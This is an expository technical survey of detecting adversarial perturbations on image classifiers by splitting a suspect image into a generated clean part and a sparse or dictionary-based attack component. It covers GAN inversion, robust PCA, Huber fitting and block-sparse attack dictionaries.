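# Detecting adversarial perturbations by splitting an image into a generated clean part and an explicit attack part

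## Adversarial perturbations, image generators and the detection task

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, computed to make a classifier label the image incorrectly. The classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. One family of detection methods treats a suspect image as the sum of a clean image and an attack component, and estimates both. These methods assume that a generative model can produce the clean image, and they model the attack component separately.

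### Perturbations and budgets

Write x for the clean image, taken as a list of n pixel values, and δ for the perturbation. The classifier receives

x' = x + δ

and the attack succeeds if the classifier's answer for x' differs from its answer for x. The attacker works under a budget ε, an upper limit on the size of δ, and there are three common ways to measure that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget allows a slight change to every pixel at once. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and an attacker can spend an ℓ1 budget on a handful of pixels.

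Small perturbation budgets can be enough to sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2022), a network classified 98.99% of clean handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset correctly. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to 0.03%. An ℓ2 budget of 2 reduced it to 44%, and an ℓ1 budget of 10 to 42%. Colour photographs need a smaller budget. In *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023), an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 made a network with 96% clean accuracy misclassify all 100 test images used from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

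### How an attacker computes δ

The attacker looks for the δ within budget that most increases the classifier's loss, which training made small and which is large when the classifier is wrong. Finding this δ exactly takes a lot of computation, so an attacker who has the network's weights can instead compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change to each pixel. To first order, adding δ raises the loss by the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. The δ that maximizes this sum depends on which norm sets the budget, and the table shows it for all three norms on a three-pixel image.

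| Budget | One-step attack | δ for g = (3, −4, 0) and ε = 1 | First-order rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε·sign(g) | (1, −1, 0) | 7 |
| ℓ2 | ε·g/‖g‖₂ | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 5 |
| ℓ1 | ε, with the sign of g, on the coordinate where g is largest in size; 0 elsewhere | (0, −1, 0) | 4 |

The ℓ∞ formula is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The rises in the last column can't be used to rank the attacks, because a budget of 1 means something different in each norm. Depending on the norm, the same gradient gives a δ that is a pattern of equal steps, a scaled copy of the gradient or a single altered pixel. These differences in shape make it possible to guess the norm from the perturbation.

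Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard stronger attack, repeats such steps. For ℓ∞, the pseudocode in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips the result so that no pixel is more than ε from its original value, and repeats. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, a projection back into the corresponding ball replaces the clipping. Because the gradient can change at every step, the final δ is no longer a simple function of one gradient, which makes it harder to model.

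### What image generators learn

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, the code, into an image G(z). The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting G so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. In the idealised case of networks with unlimited capacity, the only global optimum is a generator whose images follow the training distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs one half everywhere. Real GANs fall short of this, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that G can map too many codes to the same image. A GAN also gives no formula for the probability of an image, so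 a detector cannot directly compute how likely a suspect image is.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder maps an image to a distribution over codes and a decoder maps a code back to an image. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the training images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this bound as a reward for accurate reconstruction combined with a penalty on codes that stray from a simple prior distribution, often a Gaussian. After training, the decoder can serve as G, and the encoder can produce a code for a new image in a single pass, which an ordinary GAN cannot do. However, VAE images tend to be blurry, and a detector that looks for faint pixel patterns has to account for this blur.

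A diffusion model consists of a denoiser applied many times. Take a clean image y, add Gaussian noise n of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and train a network D to recover y. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, define the ideal denoiser as the function that makes the average of

‖D(y + n; σ) − y‖²

as small as possible, separately for each σ. They then use a striking identity: (D(x; σ) − x)/σ² is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images at x. The denoiser's correction therefore points towards more probable images, and Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves this equivalence between denoising and estimating the gradient, which the literature calls the score. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and denoises in steps while σ falls to zero, the procedure with which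 Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, obtained high-quality pictures. A diffusion model of this kind has no short code, since its starting noise is as large as the image. It also learns to remove Gaussian noise of a stated strength, and an adversarial perturbation is not Gaussian noise.

### Inversion

To use a GAN on a given image one has to run it backwards. Inversion is the search for the code whose output best matches the image:

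z* = argmin over z of ℓ(G(z), x)

where ℓ measures the distance between two images, for example by squared pixel differences. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, sort the methods into three groups. Some run gradient descent on z while G stays fixed, which gives good matches slowly. Others train an encoder to predict z, which is fast but loses detail, such as the identity of a face. Hybrids start from the encoder's guess and refine it. The problem is nonconvex, so descent can stop at a code that is far from the best one.

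A bad match can therefore occur either because the generator cannot make the image or because the search missed it. Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, used the size of the mismatch to compare GANs, on the view that it reflects what a generator can model. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), an inversion method tried on a 15-layer GAN recovered neither the code nor the image accurately. The paper points out that the remaining mismatch could have either cause.

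Xia and colleagues use the word "inversion" only for faithful reconstruction of a given image, and exclude methods that recover a clean image from a damaged one. Researchers who study adversarial attacks use it for both. In their setting, a perfect reconstruction of the attacked image x' would be a failure, because it would reproduce the perturbation too. The only thing that might prevent this is that the code is far shorter than the list of pixels, so the generator cannot produce most pixel patterns.

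### Splitting the image

The simplest way to use a generator against attacks is to invert x' directly, take G(z*) as the clean estimate and inspect the residual, meaning whatever is left. Substituting x' = x + δ shows what the residual contains:

x' − G(z*) = (x − G(z*)) + δ

The bracketed term is the generator's error on the clean image, including any error from the search. If G cannot reproduce a particular texture, the residual is large even without an attack. If the generator's error is larger than δ, as it easily can be when δ is nearly invisible, the size of the residual is little help in detecting an attack.

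The explicit split gives the attack a variable of its own:

x' ≈ G(z) + attack component

In the 2023 paper by Thaker and colleagues the attack component is D_a c_a. The columns of the matrix D_a, the attack dictionary, are perturbations computed in advance on training images and grouped in blocks by class and attack type. The vector c_a holds the weight of each column. The method fits z and c_a together, minimising

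‖x' − G(z) − D_a c_a‖² + λ‖c_a‖₁,₂

where the last norm adds up the Euclidean lengths of the blocks of c_a and so favours solutions that use few blocks. Anything that resembles neither a generated image nor a stored attack can stay in a third, unexplained part, instead of counting as attack.

This works only if the attack component is not too flexible. With 200 training images per class, ten classes and three attack types, the dictionary has 6,000 columns, while an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Unless those columns span fewer than 784 dimensions, some combination of them can be added to any G(z) to reproduce any x' exactly. Many pairs of clean image and perturbation add up to the same x', and the split is unique only if both models meet certain conditions.

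There is some evidence that including an explicit attack component helps. In their 2022 paper, Thaker and colleagues modelled the clean image with a dictionary of training images instead of a GAN, and tested the method with and without the attack component on attacked photographs of 38 people's faces. Averaged over the three norms, the dictionary method identified the right person in 96.3% of cases with the component and 70.3% without it. When the original neural network classified the cleaned image instead, the figures were 91% and 2.3%. However, face photographs under changing light suit a linear dictionary unusually well, and the experiment measured recognition of the person, not detection of the attack.

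### Flagging, attack typing and purification

Papers use "detection" and "defence" for at least three tasks, and a good result on one may be no evidence of a good result on another. Flagging, which is detection in the everyday sense, means deciding whether an input has an adversarial perturbation, so the test has to include clean images. Attack typing means identifying which kind of attack, for instance which norm, produced an input already assumed to be attacked. Purification means replacing the input with a cleaned version before classification, with or without an alarm, and is usually measured by the classifier's accuracy afterwards. Defense-GAN is a purification method because it inverts x' and passes G(z*) to the classifier.

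Both papers by Thaker and colleagues include an "attack detector" that does attack typing. It returns the block of the dictionary that best explains the perturbation, so its answer is always ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ and never "clean". The results tables leave its entry for clean images blank. On MNIST, the GAN version chose the right norm 83.7% of the time on average, against 51.9% for the dictionary version and 33% for guessing. The 2022 paper states explicitly that this task differs fundamentally from deciding whether an image is adversarial, but the method's name could lead readers to mistake 83.7% for the share of adversarial images it detects.

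Attack typing is part of a wider research programme called reverse engineering of deceptions. The US defence research agency DARPA announced the programme on 1 July 2020, with the aim of automatically recovering the tools behind attacks on machine learning and behind falsified media, according to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020). Herd reported in *Soheil Feizi Funded by DARPA to Develop Adversarial Counterattack Program* that one award went to a team that included René Vidal, a co-author of both split papers. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) proved a limit on the programme's aim for linear models. Attackers with different knowledge, abilities or aims can produce the same perturbation, so even an exact estimate of δ need not identify the attacker behind it.

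### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector usually gives each image a score and flags the image if the score is above some threshold. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) defines the true positive rate as the share of attacked images that the detector flags. The false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of clean images that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every image has a rate of 100% on both.

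Lowering the threshold can catch more attacked images but can also flag more clean ones. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC is convenient for comparing scores because it needs no threshold, and *GraphRectify* (2026) uses it as the main measure. However, a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at a low false alarm rate. For example, if 2% of clean images score above every attacked image and the other 98% score below every attacked image, AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold that allows only 1% false alarms catches no attacks. For this reason some papers, including *NeuroTrace* (2026), also report the true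 positive rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. In a million images of which 100 are adversarial, it produces about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct detections. Recent detectors do much better on standard tests. *VoteAlign* (2026) tested five attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.012. Using one threshold set on clean data alone, it flagged between 99.48% and 100% of attacked images. Its false alarm rate was 0.027%, which would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 270. These rates are for the attacks tested, and an attacker who knows the detector can compute δ to evade it as well as fool the classifier.

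## When an image can be split uniquely into two parts

### One equation with two unknowns

Without limits on the attack component, an explicit split has many solutions. In the equation

x' = G(z) + s

the attack component s has one entry for each pixel, and s = x' − G(z) solves the equation for any code z.

A generator that can only make flat grey images of five pixels can be written as G(z) = z·(1, 1, 1, 1, 1), where the number z is the brightness in arbitrary units. The suspect image x' = (2, 2, 2, 2, 5) could then be the clean image (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) with 3 added to the last pixel, or (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) with 3 subtracted from each of the other four. Most people would prefer the explanation with one altered pixel, but that preference assumes that attackers tend to change few pixels, because both splits add up to x' exactly.

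Suppose that x' has two splits, c₁ + a₁ and c₂ + a₂, with different clean images c₁ and c₂. Rearranging gives

c₁ − c₂ = a₂ − a₁

so the split is unique for every possible input exactly when no difference between two distinct clean images equals a difference between two allowed attacks. Nothing in this condition requires the attack to be sparse. *Uniform Recovery Guarantees for Quantized Corrupted Sensing Using Structured or Generative Priors* (2024), for example, proves a recovery guarantee for a signal and a corruption that each lie in the range of their own generative model.

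If the attacker may alter at most k pixels, by any amount, the difference between two allowed attacks has at most 2k nonzero entries. Any vector with at most 2k nonzero entries is also such a difference, since its nonzero entries can be divided between two attacks. The condition is therefore that any two different clean images differ in at least 2k + 1 pixels. *Outlier Detection using Generative Models with Theoretical Performance Guarantees* (Yi, Le and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is necessary and sufficient for finding the right code by looking for the fewest altered entries. Likewise, an error-correcting code can correct k errors if any two codewords differ in at least 2k + 1 places. Two different flat grey images differ in all five pixels, so the example tolerates at most two altered pixels.

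Real images can come much closer together. A generator of handwritten digits might produce a 4 and a 9 that differ only in the 20 pixels of the stroke closing the top. An attacker who fills in 10 of those pixels on the 4 produces the same image as one who erases the other 10 from the 9. No algorithm can tell whether the original was the 4 or the 9, so it can't reliably recover the label. A cap on the size of each change makes the condition easier to meet, because large differences between clean images then can't be mistaken for attacks.

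Checking the condition is difficult even for a linear generator, which multiplies its code by a fixed matrix. Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*, study data made by multiplying an unknown vector by a matrix and adding sparse corruption, which covers this case. They prove that working out what can still be recovered about the vector is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in all cases.

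They also show that some information can survive even when the split is not unique. If the five known numbers should be (a, b, a + b, a, b) and one of them is wrong, a majority vote still gives a and b, even if a and b are averages of several unknowns that cannot be recovered separately. For a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, however, with n pixels and a code of d numbers, the whole code is recoverable if an attack changes at most (n − d)/2 pixels, and above that limit not even part of it is guaranteed. For a 784-pixel digit and a code of 20 numbers, the limit would be 382 pixels, almost half the image. A trained generator's weights are not random, so this figure does not indicate how many altered pixels a real generator can tolerate.

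### Fitting both parts together

Searching for the split with the fewest altered pixels is also NP-hard in general. The usual substitute is to penalise the sum of the absolute changes, and to allow a small mismatch that belongs to neither part:

min over z, s of ½‖x' − G(z) − s‖² + λ‖s‖₁

The number λ sets the price of using the attack component. For a fixed z this problem can be solved by hand. Write r for the residual x' − G(z) in one pixel. What remains is to choose a single number s that minimises

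½(r − s)² + λ|s|

Moving s from zero towards r lowers the first term at a rate equal to the remaining gap, which starts at |r|, and raises the second at the rate λ. The move is worthwhile only if |r| is greater than λ, and it should stop once the gap has shrunk to λ. The best s is therefore

- r − λ if r > λ
- 0 if |r| ≤ λ
- r + λ if r < −λ

This rule is soft thresholding. Putting the best s back into the objective leaves a function of r alone:

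- ½r² if |r| ≤ λ
- λ|r| − ½λ² if |r| > λ

This is the Huber loss, which statisticians have used since the 1960s to fit data containing outliers. For linear regression, Gao and Moon (2024) carry out the same elimination in *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers*, and *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2013) proves that the problem with a sparse term and the Huber problem have the same optimal value and solutions that correspond one to one. Eliminating s doesn't require linearity, so it also works when G is a neural network, although the search over z is then nonconvex.

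An explicit sparse term on the pixels is therefore only a robust way of fitting G(z). Fitting G(z) with the Huber loss and then soft-thresholding the residual gives the same split without a variable for the attack. This holds because the penalty treats each pixel separately. In an attack dictionary, one coefficient can change many pixels, so eliminating the coefficients gives a different loss.

The choice of loss determines how much an unusual pixel affects the clean estimate. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that an outlier contributes quadratically to least squares and can dominate the fit, but contributes only linearly to an ℓ1 fit, which minimises the sum of absolute residuals. The Huber loss keeps most of this robustness and is smooth, which helps gradient descent. The five-pixel image gives the following results.

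| Fit | z | Residual x' − G(z) | Attack component s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.6 | (−0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 2.4) | none |
| Huber, λ = 0.4 | 2.1 | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 2.9) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 2.5) |
| Pure ℓ1 | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 3) |

Least squares returns the mean of the pixels, which spreads the error over all five and makes the four untouched pixels look too dark. The ℓ1 fit returns the median, which doesn't depend on how far out the last pixel lies. With λ = 0.4, each of the four untouched pixels pulls z down with a force equal to its residual, and the last pixel pulls z up with a force of at most 0.4. These forces balance when 4(z − 2) = 0.4, so z = 2.1. The residual in the last pixel is then 2.9, and soft thresholding subtracts 0.4, giving s₅ = 2.5. Both forms of the objective equal 1.1 at this solution.

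For any λ below 2.4, the same calculation gives z = 2 + λ/4 and s₅ = 3 − 1.25λ. This solution approaches the pure ℓ1 fit as λ goes to zero. When λ is 2.4 or more, the attack component is zero and the method is ordinary least squares. To choose λ, a detector's designer therefore needs some idea of how large attacks are and how badly the generator fits untouched pixels.

At any positive λ, the estimated attack component is too small and the clean estimate is pulled towards the attack. Gao and Moon attribute bias in regression estimates to this shrinkage. In their simulations, the ℓ1-penalised method did well when the outliers were independent of the other data but showed significant bias when the two were correlated. Their experiments don't involve images, but an attacker computes δ from the image under attack, so it would be odd to assume independence here.

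Their remedy is hard thresholding, which keeps the k largest residuals at full size, sets the rest to zero, refits, and repeats. Starting from z = 2.1 with k = 1, the first step sets s₅ = 2.9. Subtracting this from x' and averaging gives z = 2.02, and the next round gives 2.004. In this example the error shrinks fivefold each round. But the method needs a value for k, and in harder problems it can converge to a solution that is only locally optimal.

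### Two ways for the split to fail

Suppose the clean image is (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and the attacker raises three pixels, so that x' = (2, 2, 5, 5, 5). The ℓ1 fit returns the median, z = 5, with s = (−3, −3, 0, 0, 0). Searching for the fewest altered pixels gives the same wrong answer, because darkening two pixels alters fewer than brightening three. The Huber fit with λ = 0.4 is only slightly better, giving z of about 4.73. All three methods still find a nonzero attack component, so an alarm based on s could detect the attack even though the clean estimate is wrong. Purification would suffer more, because the classifier would receive the wrong image.

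The split cannot detect an attack along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), even if the attack causes the classifier to make an error. If the attacker adds 0.5 to every pixel, x' is (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), which the generator reproduces exactly with z = 2.5. The residual and s are both zero for any choice of loss or λ. The attack equals a difference between two clean images, so x' is itself a clean image under the model.

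Standard ℓ∞ attacks usually have neither of these forms. They change nearly every pixel by a small amount with varying signs, as in x' = (2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9, 2.1). With λ = 0.4, the fit gives z = 2.02 and every residual is below the threshold, so s is zero and the perturbation ends up in the unexplained part. Sparsity in pixels is the wrong assumption for such attacks, though they may still be sparse in an attack dictionary.

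Replacing the count of altered pixels with the ℓ1 norm can also lead to the wrong split. Yi and colleagues show that an ℓ1 fit succeeds for changes of any size and sign only if, for every other clean image, the total absolute difference from the true one is smaller on the attacked pixels than on the rest. Suppose the generator is instead G(z) = z·(1, 1, 1, 1, 10), so that the last pixel varies ten times as strongly as the others. The clean image for z = 2 is (2, 2, 2, 2, 20), and an attacker who subtracts 10 from the last pixel produces (2, 2, 2, 2, 10). The true split needs a total change of 10. Setting z = 1 needs a change of 1 in each of the first four pixels, for a total of 4, so the ℓ1 fit selects z = 1. Counting altered pixels would have selected the true split. An attacker can therefore gain by altering the pixels that vary most with the generator's code.

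### Robust PCA

Statisticians studied this kind of separation before deep generators existed. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a low-dimensional subspace that lies close to a set of data, and a single grossly wrong entry can ruin its answer. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, wrote a data matrix M as L + S, where L has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all its columns, and S is sparse. In one application each column is a photograph of the same face under different light. L then holds the face and S picks up shadows and reflections. They proposed to solve

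minimise ‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M

where ‖L‖* is the sum of the singular values of L, a convex stand-in for its rank.

They noted that the task seems impossible at first because there are twice as many unknowns as known numbers. Some matrices have no meaningful split. For example, a matrix with a single 1 in the corner and zeros elsewhere is both sparse and low-rank. Likewise, if S cancels one whole column of L, no method can restore that column.

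Two assumptions rule out such cases. The patterns in L must be spread over many entries, a property called incoherence, and the positions of the nonzero entries of S must be uniformly random. For an n × n matrix, the method with λ = 1/√n then recovers both parts exactly with probability approaching 1 as n grows. The rank of L may be as large as a constant times n/(log n)², where the constant is smaller for less incoherent matrices. S may corrupt a constant fraction of all entries, and the corrupted entries can have any size and sign.

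An attacker does not choose positions at random, though. Candès and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier condition by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which does not assume randomness but guarantees far less. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10, that condition can hold only if S corrupts fewer than about one entry in 1,200. Robust PCA also learns the clean model from many images, whereas a detector usually has one suspect image and a generator trained beforehand.

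### Robust autoencoders for anomaly detection

*Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders* (Zhou and Paffenroth, 2017) replaces the low-rank part of robust PCA with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The method splits the data as X = L_D + S, where the autoencoder reconstructs L_D well and S holds the exceptions. Training alternates between fitting the autoencoder to X minus the current S and soft-thresholding the new reconstruction errors to update S. The method needs no clean training data, but the problem is nonconvex and the paper gives no proof that training converges.

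They first tested whether the split protects what the network learns, by inverting between 10 and 350 of the 784 pixels in each MNIST digit and training only on the damaged images. A separate classifier then tried to identify the digits from the compressed representation. With 80 to 300 inverted pixels, the classifier's error rate was up to 30% higher using features from an ordinary autoencoder than using features from the robust one. With fewer inverted pixels the two did about equally well, and with more, neither was useful.

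Their anomaly test comes closer to flagging images. They mixed 265 images of other digits into 4,859 images of the digit 4 and used a penalty that makes each image's row of S either entirely zero or nonzero. They counted an image as anomalous if its row was nonzero, which means its reconstruction error was greater than λ. The best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.64, compared with 0.37 for Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector. Both scores come from settings chosen to maximise F1 using the true labels, so they are optimistic for a user without labels.

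These anomalies were entire images of the wrong digit, which are much easier to see than adversarial perturbations. They also do not fit the original robust PCA model. *Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out that robust PCA assumes few entries of the data matrix are corrupted, whereas in anomaly detection whole data points may be corrupted. Zhou and Paffenroth's row penalty addresses this by grouping the entries of each image.

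### Sparse-Gen

The sparse term can also have the opposite meaning. Dhar, Grover and Ermon (2018), in *Modeling Sparse Deviations for Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, worked on compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Earlier work had looked for an image in the generator's range that matched the measurements. That approach did well with few measurements and then stopped improving, because the true image usually contains something that the generator cannot make. Their method, Sparse-Gen, models the true image as G(z) + ν, where ν is sparse, and solves

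min over z, ν of ‖ν‖₁ + λ‖A(G(z) + ν) − y‖²

where y holds the measurements and A is the matrix that produced them. If the measurements are the pixels themselves, A is the identity, and this is the same optimisation problem as the split into clean image and attack, apart from the scaling of λ.

In Sparse-Gen, however, ν is real content that the generator missed, and the method returns G(z) + ν as the restored image. Given (2, 2, 2, 2, 5), a pure ℓ1 version would treat the last pixel as a bright spot the generator failed to draw and return the image unchanged. A detector based on the same calculation would report an attack of size 3 on that pixel. The calculation can't distinguish missed content from an attack, so an imperfect clean model can produce false alarms. For example, if the generator never learned to draw a mole on a face, the detector could report the mole as a perturbation.

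Dhar and colleagues prove that, with enough random Gaussian measurements, the error of the restored image is bounded by the sum of three terms. The first is proportional to the distance between the true image and the nearest image of the form G(z) + ν, where ν has at most l nonzero entries. The second is proportional to the measurement noise, and the third is a small slack. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of measurements needs to grow only as d + l, where d is the length of the code. The guarantee requires either codes of bounded size and a generator whose output cannot change too fast with its code, or a generator built from ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero. It also assumes that the optimization finds the ideal solution, which gradient descent does not ensure.

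This theorem bounds the error of the sum G(z) + ν, but not the error of each part. The sum is no use to a detector, which already has it in x'. A variant of Sparse-Gen that lets ν be sparse in some other representation might solve this problem. The content the generator misses and the attack could then be separate variables with different kinds of sparsity, though the uniqueness condition would have to hold for G(z) and both variables together.

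### Outliers and generators

Yi and colleagues treat the sparse term as corruption. Their measurements are y = Ax + e, where x is a clean image in the range of G and e is a sparse vector of outliers, for instance from faulty sensors. They describe their problem as fundamentally different from Sparse-Gen because the outliers come from the measurement, not the signal. This distinction is real for compressed measurements, where each number combines all the pixels, but it becomes a matter of interpretation when A is the identity.

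The paper also shows that a class of linear networks satisfies the uniqueness condition. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers and no layer is narrower than the code, then with probability 1 the search for the fewest outliers recovers the code despite up to (n − 1 − d)/2 outliers. The paper extends this result to leaky ReLU units, which scale negative values down instead of setting them to zero. The extension is less secure because its proof treats the rescaled weights as independent Gaussian numbers, although the rescaling depends on which two codes are being compared. The argument doesn't cover ordinary ReLU units, because setting values to zero can make different codes indistinguishable.

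In experiments with a VAE for MNIST and a GAN for celebrity faces, the ℓ1 methods recovered recognisable images despite three outliers, while least squares failed. On MNIST, 100 measurements were enough. The outliers had values between 5,000 and 10,000, far larger than any pixel budget permits. The experiments are good evidence that least squares is fragile, but they provide little evidence that an ℓ1 fit can isolate a faint perturbation.

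Jalal, Dimakis and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, dropped the sparse term. Their method divides the measurements into batches and computes the squared error of each batch. It then looks for a code z that no other code z' beats by much, where the margin is the median over batches of the difference between their errors. With one pixel per batch, the five-pixel example gives z = 2, because four of the five batches fit that value perfectly and the other one doesn't affect the median.

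Their theorem covers ReLU generators and allows a small constant fraction of samples to be corrupted, including through errors in the measurement matrix. The number of measurements must grow as the code length times the number of layers times log n. The squared error of the recovered image is then at most a constant times the noise variance plus the optimisation error. The true image must lie in the generator's range, and the uncorrupted rows of the measurement matrix must be random with well-behaved fourth moments. Corrupted samples can take any value but are chosen at random, which again gives the adversary less freedom than a real attacker has. Ordinary pixels are not random mixtures of the whole image, so the guarantee does not directly apply to a suspect photograph.

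In one of their experiments with corrupted measurements of celebrity faces, least squares, ℓ1 fitting and a method that discards the worst-fitting data could all return images that looked little like the original. A good generator produces only convincing images, so these failures can still look like real faces. A detector that relies on a clean estimate therefore can't treat a natural-looking G(z) as evidence that the split is right.

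### The Huber loss with diffusion models

Recent work uses the same losses with diffusion models in place of the generator. In *Outlier-Robust Diffusion Solvers for Inverse Problems*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine a diffusion model with the Huber loss, which they minimise by repeated weighted least squares. A measurement whose residual r exceeds the threshold in absolute value gets a weight equal to the threshold divided by |r|, and the others get a weight of 1. In the five-pixel example at λ = 0.4, the last pixel gets a final weight of 0.4/2.9, or about 0.14, and the weighted mean of the pixels is again 2.1. Their method beat recent diffusion-based solvers in most tests on images with randomly placed outliers.

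Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, asked how far bad measurements can shift the whole distribution of reconstructed images. For a widely used diffusion sampler, their bound on the shift grows with the square of the measurement error, so it offers no protection against a large outlier. They prove that, for linear measurements, giving large residuals suitably less weight keeps the shift below a fixed limit, however extreme the corruption. An adversarial perturbation, however, is normally small enough that its residuals keep almost their full weight.

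## In what sense an attack is sparse

A robust fit can isolate an attack that changes a few pixels by a lot, but a standard ℓ∞ attack changes nearly every pixel slightly. To separate such a perturbation from a clean image, a detector needs a representation other than pixel values, in which the perturbation has few nonzero components.

### Pixels and patches

Pixel sparsity suits attackers who alter only a small part of the image. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish three ways to count what changed. Element-wise sparsity counts each changed colour value. Pixel-wise sparsity counts a changed pixel once, however many of its three colour values change, and group-wise sparsity counts changed groups of neighbouring pixels. Changing the red value of 12 scattered pixels alters 12 elements and 12 pixels.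 Changing all three colour values in a 2 × 2 square of pixels also alters 12 elements, but only four pixels, which can all belong to one group.

Early few-pixel attacks used an evolutionary algorithm to find a single pixel whose change fooled the network. They put no limit on the size of the change, so the altered pixel was often visible, and later attacks limited both the number of pixels and the size of each change. For attacks on connected regions, Heshmati and colleagues divide the image into small windows and add a penalty for each one:

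1 − exp(−E/2σ²)

where E is the sum of the squared changes in the window. As σ shrinks, the penalty approaches 0 for an untouched window and 1 for any other, so the attack concentrates in a few windows. The windows may overlap, which lets the optimisation choose where the altered region lies.

A detector can group pixels in the same way to find a patch. Let r be the list of residuals in one window, and choose the attack component s for that window by minimising

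½‖r − s‖² + λ‖s‖₂

The reasoning behind soft thresholding still applies, but to the length of the whole list. If ‖r‖₂ is at most λ, the best s is zero, and otherwise s points in the same direction as r and is shorter by λ. Suppose four pixels in a window each have a residual of 0.3 and λ is 0.4. Thresholding the pixels separately gives zero everywhere. The list of all four has length 0.6, so the grouped fit shortens it to 0.2, which makes each entry of s 0.1. Grouping can therefore detect a patch that is too faint to detect pixel by pixel. It can also turn the generator's errors into false alarms, since these tend to cluster too, for instance along an edge drawn slightly out of place.

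Neither kind of sparsity fits an ℓ∞ attack, which alters almost every window as well as almost every pixel.

### A dictionary of attacks

Thaker and colleagues (2022) measured sparsity in stored attacks instead of pixels. The columns of their attack dictionary D_a are stored attacks, each scaled to length 1 and grouped into blocks by class and attack type. Ten digits and three norms give 30 blocks. They argue that an attack on a new image is a combination of columns from the one block that matches its class and attack type.

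If the attacked image is one of the stored training images, a single column is enough. For a new image, all the weights within the block may be nonzero. The perturbation is then block-sparse, because only one of the 30 blocks is active, but not sparse in the ordinary sense.

The full dictionary may be able to reproduce any MNIST image, but one block of 200 columns spans at most 200 of the 784 dimensions. Projecting a perturbation in a random direction onto such a block would remove about three quarters of its squared length, on average. If one block reproduces new attacks much better than that, the attacks must have something in common.

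### The argument for block sparsity

Thaker and colleagues justify the model for networks built from ReLU units, in four steps:

1. A ReLU network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) within each of many regions of image space.
2. The loss gradients at all images in one region therefore lie in one subspace of low dimension.
3. The region that contains a test image also contains a training image of the same class.
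4. The attack on the test image is therefore a combination of training attacks of the same type.

The affine regions exist because a ReLU unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. For all images that switch on the same units, the network is just a chain of matrix multiplications and additions. These images form a region S, in which the vector of class scores is

f(x) = P_Sᵀx + q

The matrix P_S has one row per pixel and one column per class, and each column is the gradient of one class score with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss at any image in S is

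g = P_S v

where v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. So g is a combination of at most C fixed vectors, where C is the number of classes. With the usual cross-entropy loss, v equals the predicted class probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Its entries add up to zero, which removes one more dimension. For ten digits, all gradients in a region lie in a subspace of at most nine dimensions, although each gradient has 784 entries.

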